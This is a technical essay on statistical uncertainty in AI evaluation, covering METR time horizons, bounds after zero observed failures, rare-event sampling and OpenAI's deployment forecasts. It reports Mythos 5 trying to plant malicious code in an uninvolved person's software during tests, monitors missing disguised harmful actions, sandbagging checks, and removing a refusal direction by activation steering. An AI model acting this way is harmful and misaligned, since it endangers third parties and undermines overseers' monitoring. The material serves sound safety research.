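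Barry was least certain about the noise in the human times. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, as extreme values in noisy data usually are, and this inflates the horizons of models whose horizons are near the length of the longest tasks. To gauge the effect, Barry added more noise to the human times, saw how the fitted horizons moved, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This extrapolation is rough. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, Opus 4.6's horizon increased by anywhere from 0% to 150%. A simpler check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

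Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate inside the published interval. That is true for each change alone, but most of the changes lower the 50% time horizon, and their effects can add up. With private tasks only and the correction for noise, estimates for Opus 4.6 from four different curves range from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes. Two of the four fall just below the published interval, which starts at 5.3 hours (5 hours 18 minutes). For a recent model, these corrections are a reason to give the lower half of METR's interval more weight than "plus or minus" implies.

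### Tasks that nobody wrote

Barry argues that the choice of tasks causes more uncertainty than any choice of analysis, often a factor of two in either direction, and that the confidence interval already includes this uncertainty. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and tasks of the same length differ in topic and in how tidy they are. The result for private tasks supports the first claim, since removing 15% of the suite changed Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon more than any alternative curve did.

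Some evidence also suggests that the intervals are reliable for the kind of tasks METR writes. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new values generally fell inside the old intervals. This is a weak test because the two suites shared many tasks.

The second part of Barry's argument holds only for kinds of task that are already in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon as the human completion time at which a model's success rate, averaged over all tasks of that length in a population, is 50%. A different population gives a different horizon. The bootstrap treats the 79 families as a sample from the population, and its redraws can repeat or omit families but can't add new ones. If no family requires a model to find and click buttons on a screen, no redraw will contain such a task, however many redraws are run.

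When METR applied the same method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. At that ratio, Opus 4.5's software horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would correspond to about 3 to 7 minutes for visual computer use. METR measured the ratio on earlier models, so these figures are only an illustration, but they are far below the interval's lower limit of 1 hour 49 minutes. Testing more software tasks would narrow the interval but wouldn't account for this difference between fields.

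METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Horizons can also differ between kinds of software work, which readers are less likely to expect. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. Developers also train models extensively on tasks that a program can score, which could raise results on METR's suite more than results at work.

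Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based time horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from scores on another index instead of using measured ones, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But an error of a few hundred percent would still leave most of the gap, and OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

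### Re-analyses by outsiders

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, analysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a *spline*, a flexible curve fitted to the data, and required only that difficulty never fall as human time increases.

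Their preferred version also uses *item-response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together. It can be written as

log-odds of success = ability of the AI model − β × difficulty of the task

difficulty = f(human time) + family effect + task effect

The function f is the spline. The family and task effects let two tasks with the same human time differ in difficulty, and another term accounts for the agreement between repeated attempts.

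The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range were about equally hard for AI models. An increase in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The new method predicted results on left-out task families better than the logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. It substantially changed the 50% horizons of six models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new values lie outside METR's 95% intervals.

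Those six are older models, from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so this correction hardly affects recent horizons. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow a straight line, and METR's curve would not show where they depart from it.

The choice of curve matters less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems. An alternative formula, in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time humans need, gave very similar rankings and horizons of a comparable order of magnitude.

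The choice of statistical model matters far more at 80% success. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) used a Bayesian analysis and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten. For one recent model, Moss's method gave about 5 minutes and METR's gave 42. A statistician who works with METR replied with another Bayesian model, whose 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suggested that the two analyses differed in how they treated tasks without measured human times. Both analyses start from METR's data and average over easy and hard tasks of the same length. Their estimates of the task length a model can handle reliably therefore differ more than tenfold because of the statistical model alone.

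Another re-analysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), included the uncertainty in human times in the intervals, accounting for the small number of human attempts per task and for tasks that no human completed. The intervals became only 14% wider. Independent errors in the lengths of 228 tasks largely cancel, since some tasks are longer than recorded and others are shorter.

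Errors in recorded human times do not cancel if all tasks share them. METR's curve depends on human time only through its ratio to the horizon, t/h, so if every recorded time is 2.3 times too long, the fitted horizon is also exactly 2.3 times too long. ErnestScribbler considered a shared error as large as the typical spread between people and found that it moved horizons by this factor in either direction. Such an error could easily occur, because METR hires skilled professionals who are new to each task, and top engineers at an AI company or people who already knew the project would be faster.

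METR averages only the times of successful human attempts, which also affects every horizon. A person who gives up after five hours has still provided evidence that the task is long, and including failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. Barry's correction for noise lowers horizons by about as much, so it isn't clear whether better human data would raise or lower METR's figures overall. Kwa defends leaving out the failures by arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

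### Why the trend is firmer than any single level

METR's best-known result is that the time horizons of leading models have grown exponentially. METR estimates this trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, all the points move up equally, and the slope, and therefore the doubling time, doesn't change. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, including those that more than doubled the horizons.

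METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so a twofold error is comparatively small. Such an error also has little effect on the date at which the trend reaches a given level. With a doubling time of four months, even a tenfold error in all horizons moves that date by only 13 months, because a tenfold change is about 3.3 doublings.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. Suppose measured horizons rose 64-fold in two years, or six doublings of four months each. If the latest horizon is double its true value because METR overestimated its longest tasks, the real increase was 32-fold and the doubling time was 4.8 months. This concern is realistic because the statistician who works with METR estimated, in the discussion of Moss's analysis, that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times. ErnestScribbler raises the opposite possibility,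 that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the real trend would be steeper. Testing this requires data that METR has not published.

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, which suggests that the growth is not limited to its own task suite. In a comment at Transformer, a critic objects that this confirmation is weaker than it looks because many of the other benchmarks also rely on guesses of how long tasks take humans, and AI companies train their models for those benchmarks too. An error shared by all the benchmarks would not make their trends disagree.

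The past trend is also much more certain than any forecast based on it. Assuming exponential growth, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval from 3.7 to 5.1 months. But three other growth curves fitted the same data equally well. The 95% interval for the date when the time horizon reaches 125 years ran from June 2031 to October 2033 with steady exponential growth, and from July 2028 to March 2032 with a curve that allows growth to accelerate. Each interval is valid only if its growth curve is right, and the data could not show which one was.

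### New tasks, and Epoch AI's Bayesian index

In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

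Longer tasks provide results beyond the time horizon, which the old suite lacked. They are also harder and more expensive to time, because each human attempt can take days. A confidence interval computed only by resampling tasks will therefore narrow, while the uncertainty it omits about human times may grow.

METR also tested models on work that a program can't score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, but it rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These ratings don't translate into hours, and the interval around a horizon on checkable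 tasks gives no information about tasks like these. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

The research group Epoch AI measures general capability without using human times. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Few models have scores on every benchmark, so Epoch compares the difficulty of two benchmarks using models with scores on both. Like Nguyen and Fithian's method, the index builds on item-response theory. Errors in human times can't affect the index, but its units have no everyday meaning, whereas a reader can picture a 12-hour task.

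Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian model in 2026 to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare AI models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). A Bayesian analysis produces many plausible sets of abilities, each covering all the AI models. The probability that one AI model is ahead of another is the share of sets in which it has the higher ability. METR's separate bootstraps can't provide this probability, because the redraws for one AI model are not matched with those for another.

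The Bayesian index still depends on choices made before the calculation. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that its results are sensitive to how perfect scores are treated. Such models commonly use a log-odds scale, on which a score of 100% is infinite, so an analyst may *clip* it, or replace it with a slightly lower number. A score clipped to 99% has log-odds of 4.6, and one clipped to 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9, a difference as large as that between scores of 50% and 91%. A credible interval computed with one clipping value does not include the uncertainty about that value. As models approach perfect scores on more benchmarks, the choice will affect more of the data.

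## Upper bounds when testing finds no failures

METR's intervals are narrowest when the suite has many tasks that the model fails about half the time. Tests for the most serious behaviours often produce no failures. The textbook standard error is then zero, but an evaluator can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a software project belonging to a real person who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up study that placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would do something similar. In each exercise, the model had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to break into it. Mythos 5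 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in none of its 300 runs, and GPT-5.5 in none of its 500.

### The rule of three

Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

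The approximation, known as the *rule of three*, works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996. It gives an upper bound of 1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5.

A model that fails in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. For a model that fails in 0.1% of runs, the chance is 74%, so a test of this size can hardly distinguish it from a model that never fails.

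Other methods give somewhat different bounds for the same 300 clean runs:

| Method | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Rule of three | 1.00% |
| Exact, one-sided | 0.99% |
| Clopper-Pearson, upper end of a two-sided interval | 1.22% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 0.99% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.64% |
| Bayesian, prior with a mean of 0.1% | 0.23% |

The Clopper-Pearson limit is higher because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end. The flat prior nearly reproduces the exact bound. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, so its upper bound is lower. The last row uses a Beta(1, 999) prior, which is equivalent to about 1,000 earlier runs without a failure. Its upper bound was already 0.30% before the test, so the 300 runs lowered it by only 0.07 percentage points. A reader who sees a Bayesian bound far below 3/n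 should ask where the prior came from.

The bound rises quickly with the first few failures, to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two. Mythos 5.1 delivered malicious code in one of its 300 runs (0.3%), so its upper bound is 1.6%. Opus 5.5's bound is 0.6 points lower because of that single run, so the difference is weak evidence that Opus 5.5 is safer.

A bound of 1% would also permit 10,000 failures in a million runs once the model is in use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even a failure rate of one in a million produces an average of one harmful answer a day if users send a million requests a day. To lower the upper bound to one in a million, an evaluator needs three million independent runs without a failure. The detection threshold in OpenAI's forecasts of new behaviours rests on similar arithmetic.

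Evaluators can count only the failures they notice, so if they detect a share s of real failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). If testers missed half the failures, the bound for Opus 5.5 would double to 2%. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance), overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. To turn this into a bound, a reader would need to know how many completions the monitoring covered and what share of real cases it would detect.

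That share could be low for these behaviours. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in one of the company's security incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, report no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models. An upper bound on actual sabotage would again have to allow for cases the testers could not recognise or confirm.

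Two models can also go without failures in testing for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 did not attack, its written reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, and in some runs the model developed and tested an attack that it never delivered. GPT-5.5's upper bound of 0.6% therefore applies to exercises with similar obstacles, and its failure rate could be much higher where attacks are easier.

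### Repeated runs and separate scenarios

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but AISI ran each of its 100 scenarios three times with Opus 5.5 and five times with GPT-5.5. How much the repeats lower the upper bound depends on how a model's failures are spread over scenarios. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the average failure rate over all scenarios of the same kind, after 1,000 runs without a failure on either 1,000 scenarios or ten.

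| How failures are spread | 1,000 scenarios, one run each | 10 scenarios, 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Every scenario fails equally often | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Some fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Some fail 30% of the time, the rest never | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Some always fail, the rest never | 0.3% | 26% |

The last row depends only on the number of scenarios. If a share f of scenarios always fails, the chance that ten random scenarios include none of those is (1 − f)^10, which is 5% when f is 26%. Running each scenario a hundred times doesn't help, because one run is enough to reveal such a failure. With one run in each of 1,000 random scenarios, the bound is 0.3% however the failures are spread across scenarios.

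An evaluator who has seen no failures can't tell whether failures would cluster, and so can't tell which row applies. The pessimistic rows are plausible for agents, since a model's repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks mostly had the same outcome. For Opus 5.5, the bound is 1% if every scenario is equally risky and 3% if some scenarios always fail. For GPT-5.5, the bounds are 0.6% and 3%, because its two extra runs per scenario lower only the optimistic bound.

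Järviniemi and colleagues also restarted the original incident 225 times in simulation with Opus 5.5 and saw no attack. They used nine versions of the model's notes, which varied in how much evidence they gave that the target was a real person. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack rate is 1.3% for restarts of this incident. But the runs count as roughly one observation about other incidents, and the 95% upper bound after one scenario without an attack is 95%.

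Even separate scenarios add little information if they closely resemble each other. A single automated pipeline wrote all 100 of AISI's scenarios, and all were cybersecurity exercises using the same simulator. The bounds apply to further exercises from that pipeline. Järviniemi and colleagues state that they have no evidence on how far the results extend to other situations.

### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

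Engineers had faced this problem decades earlier with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems that are allowed to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets this limit, which would take 34 years even with 10,000 copies running at once.

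Butler and Finelli also examined ways to avoid so much testing. *Reliability-growth models* track how the time between failures lengthens as programmers fix bugs, and extrapolate, but they also need an impractical amount of testing. Engineers can instead combine several separately written programs, so that the system fails only if more than one program fails. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. But to show that the failures are independent at this level, a tester would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system directly.

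The same objection applies to an AI developer who multiplies the miss rates of two safeguards. If each one misses one attack in 1,000, the pair misses one in a million only if attacks that get past one safeguard are no more likely than others to get past the second. In a test of 10,000 attacks, probably none would get past both safeguards, whether the true rate was one in a million or one in 100,000.

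Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the question from a Bayesian direction. They asked how long a system is likely to keep working after a test without failures. If the analyst knows almost nothing beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a chance of about

t / (t + s)

of running for another s hours without one. It therefore has only an even chance of getting through a second period as long as the test. The version for separate runs, with a flat prior, is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) for the next k runs. After 300 clean independent runs, the chance that the next 300 are also clean is 50%, and the chance that the next 30,000 are clean is 1%.

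An analyst can be more confident only by starting with a strong belief in the system, and the evidence for that belief has to come from outside the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered experience with similar systems, knowledge of a system's structure and formal proof, and doubted that these could support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. (Conservative Bayesian inference, a later method, requires the analyst to state only part of a prior.)

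Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. In the United States, human drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least that safe, a company would need

2.996 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the company would have to observe about 96 deaths.

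Less severe events are more common, so the distances for them are much shorter. Similarly, in AI evaluation, a few hundred runs can give a useful bound on rude answers but not on catastrophic actions.

AI evaluators can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so time is a smaller obstacle for them than for carmakers. Generating three million answers to short prompts is expensive but possible, while writing three million realistic agent scenarios that differ in ways that matter is much harder. Developers also replace their models every few months, and tests of an old model that found no failures are evidence about a new one only if there is reason to think the two behave alike.

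### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

The rule of three uses only whether each run passed or failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that it produces a harmful answer, even if that probability is very small. The more prompts users send, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues measure this growth in a small test and extrapolate it to a larger number of prompts:

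1. Estimate the failure probability p of each of m test prompts. The evaluator can sample many answers, or calculate the model's probability of producing one specific harmful text.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Set the share to 1/n, where n is the expected number of prompts in use, and solve for the score: ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
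5. Convert the score back to a probability: p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of very different distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow the Gumbel shape, for which the relationship in step 3 becomes a straight line far enough out in the tail.

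Suppose that in a test with 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% each have a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 1%. Extending the line through these two points divides −ln p by 1.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, where p is the riskiest prompt's failure probability. The forecast for p is then 4.6% among 10,000 prompts, 13% among 100,000 and 26% among a million. The evaluator may have seen no harmful answer in a single pass through the original 1,000 prompts.

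To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to produce one specific harmful text about each substance. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast this probability for the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts, were too low 72% of the time.

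The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Users of the method can therefore expect mostly reasonable forecasts and some very poor ones. For the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the harmful text, forecasts made from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

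A specific sentence is only a stand-in for harmful help, since a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. They considered only substances for which no prompt in a sample of 100 had a failure probability above one half. They then forecast whether any prompt in a larger set would have a failure probability above one half, and were right 75% of the time.

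This method replaces direct observation with two assumptions. The first is that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens if they don't, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. The second is that the line through the ten riskiest test prompts stays straight beyond them. This second assumption would fail if one prompt in 50,000 belonged to a type that completely disables the model's safeguards. A test with 1,000 prompts would probably contain none of this type, and the results on the other prompts would not reveal that the type exists.

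The forecasts have no error bars, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. A bootstrap over the test prompts could show how much the line depends on which prompts were sampled, but not whether it stays straight beyond the tested range. The largest extrapolation they checked was three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use would require six. The method also needs at least ten prompts with measurable failure probabilities, so it can't be applied to a result like Opus 5.5's, which had zero failures in every scenario.

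### Sampling from a less safe model

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can make failures common on purpose and then correct for having done so. *Importance sampling* draws answers from an altered model and gives each answer x the weight

w(x) = probability of x under the original model / probability of x under the altered model

The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of answers sampled.

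Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer to a request once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version gives it half the time. The weight of that answer is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, so the estimated rate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is correct. Its standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate. Sampling from the original model would take five million answers to reach the same precision, and 500 answers from it would contain no failures 95% of the time.

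In practice, the reduction in the number of answers needed is much smaller, because a model can word a failure in many ways and the altered model doesn't make all of them more likely by the same factor. Angell and colleagues report that they matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They build the altered model with *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. They compare the average activity on harmful and harmless prompts, treat the difference as a "refusal direction", and partly remove the activity along that direction at every step.

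A heavily altered model fails more often, but its answers also differ more from the original model's, which makes the weights erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the altered model close to the original. They can mix the two models' next-word probabilities, or let the altered model write only the opening of an answer and the original write the rest. They choose the steering strength, the mix and the switching point by running a search on 10% of the requests.

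The study tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. With one greedy answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 74% for Llama and 64% for Qwen. For Olmo 3 7B, it rose from 0.3% to 18%. Even for the most cautious model in the test, a single harmless answer was weak evidence that the model would always answer that request safely.

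Estimates from 1,000 weighted answers generally agreed with the rates in those 10,000 ordinary answers, but this comparison can't confirm very low estimates. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no harmful answers in 10,000, for which the true rate could be as high as about 0.03%. Even for a request with ten harmful answers, the 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of their published estimates are far lower, including 5 in a trillion for the model Phi-4, a figure that no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could check.

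### Failures that the altered model misses

Importance sampling is correct on average if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. With a limited number of samples, the altered model must also produce those answers often enough for them to appear in the sample. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls failure to do so *under-coverage*.

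Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, A with probability 0.00002 and B with probability 0.00008. The altered model produces A half the time but B only once in 100,000 answers. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model will almost certainly contain no B, so the estimate will be about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. Its standard error will be small because the 250 or so examples of A all have the same weight. If B does appear once, its weight is 8 and the estimate rises to 0.016, 160 times the true rate. Nearly every estimate is therefore too low, even though the average over endless repetitions is correct.

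Mistakes by the judge can also distort the estimate much more here than in ordinary sampling. In the earlier example, the altered model gives harmless answers half as often as the original, so each has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a sample of 500, that mistake adds 0.4 percentage points to an estimate that should be 0.01%.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had earlier applied importance sampling to inputs instead of answers. They fed random strings of tokens to very small language models, with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a chosen target would be the model's most likely next token. They established the true probabilities with four billion inputs, then gave each estimation method only about 65,000, too few to see events with probabilities between one in a billion and one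 in 100,000. Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the target likely and reweighted the results.

If failures depend on something like a secret password, a search may find none of them. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried *activation extrapolation*, which does not require an example of a failure. The best version splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real states into about four billion artificial ones. The method fails if the parts are related in the rare cases that matter, which can happen even when they are uncorrelated overall. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other targets. Evaluators would not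 have such known probabilities for real catastrophic failures.

Later work has extended both approaches. Yang and colleagues train the altered model by changing its weights, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, this training needs no examples of the failure, and finding examples can be the hardest part. Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in the tests that were easiest to check, their method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. On GPT-2 Small, for events rarer than one in ten million, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. The models had 2.6 billion parameters or fewer, and the events that were easiest to check were simple, such as whether a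 certain token appeared.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the original, unaltered model. The method starts many answers, pauses at intervals, and uses the model's internal activity to judge which partial answers look more likely to end in a failure. It then shifts the remaining sampling towards those answers. This relies on failures showing early signs in the internal activity. If a dangerous answer looks ordinary until its last few words, the method will sample elsewhere and probably miss it.

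The direction of an error matters as well as its size in a safety decision, because an estimate that is ten times too high may delay a release, while one that is ten times too low may let a dangerous model through. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods on small models. Their own method often did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but methods that tended to overestimate did better when the penalties were unequal.

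### From one prompt to many

The methods that sample answers estimate the risk of one fixed prompt, so a very low estimate may apply only to that prompt's exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase.

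They then used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst failure probability among the rest, with a method similar to that of Jones and colleagues. The predictions were accurate, but they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request had versions in both sets. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests. Predicting the risk of new requests is harder, and a fair test of that would keep all paraphrases of a request in the same set.

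Importance sampling is also difficult to use on long agent runs, because the weight of an answer is a product over all its tokens. If the altered model makes each token of a harmful answer 1% less likely than the original does, the weight after 1,000 tokens is (1/0.99)^1,000, or about 23,000. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason before replying, whereas AISI's hacking exercises ran for up to 200 turns. The method also requires access to the model's weights, or at least to its token probabilities and some way of altering it. Outside evaluators of closed models rarely have that access, so for a model like Opus 5.5 they depend mostly on how many different scenarios they can run.

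## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour checked against deployment

The bounds in the previous section apply to further runs of the same test. To learn whether a test result also holds in use, an evaluator has to count the same failures after release, and few have published such a comparison. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's forecasts of how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT with the rates measured after release.

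### How deployment simulation works

*Deployment simulation* uses real conversations in place of invented test prompts. The evaluator

1. samples user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keeps each conversation up to that message (the *prefix*),
2. has the unreleased model write the next reply,
3. runs an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies,
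4. has a grader model label every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, and takes the share of flagged replies as the forecast,
5. runs the same grader on real replies after the release.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They forecast 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with self-harm, and most of the other nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results.

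The method estimates an unusually well-defined quantity, the share of replies that the grader would flag in a specified part of ChatGPT traffic over a stated period. The prompts come from real users, and models mistook simulated conversations for tests about as rarely as they did real ones. The remaining gap between simulation and deployment comes from changes in what users write and differences between the simulated and real software.

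The slice, however, contains only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, OpenAI's own employees, the coding agent Codex, and the API through which other companies' software uses the models. Someone planning to misuse a model might well prefer a temporary chat or the API. Because the forecast and the later count both omit this excluded traffic, close agreement between them doesn't show whether the forecast holds there.

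The comparison also can't reveal errors by the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, which labelled both sets of replies. If it missed half of all harassment, the forecast and the observed rate would both be half the true rate, and the forecast would look just as accurate.

### Forecasts made blind, but revised after release

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence because the researchers finalized them before seeing the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

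Even some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made after release. The team registered a first set in March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, more than six weeks after the launch. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the results did not influence the revision, but only the first set could have informed a decision about the release.

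The revision made the harassment forecast less accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. The revised forecast was 36.5, and the observed rate was 63.4.

After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the methods they were comparing with deployment simulation. One was a transcription error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They report the corrected results, which make deployment simulation look less impressive in both comparisons.

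### Results against two simpler methods

The first method compared with simulation was OpenAI's existing test with "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. Across three releases, the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

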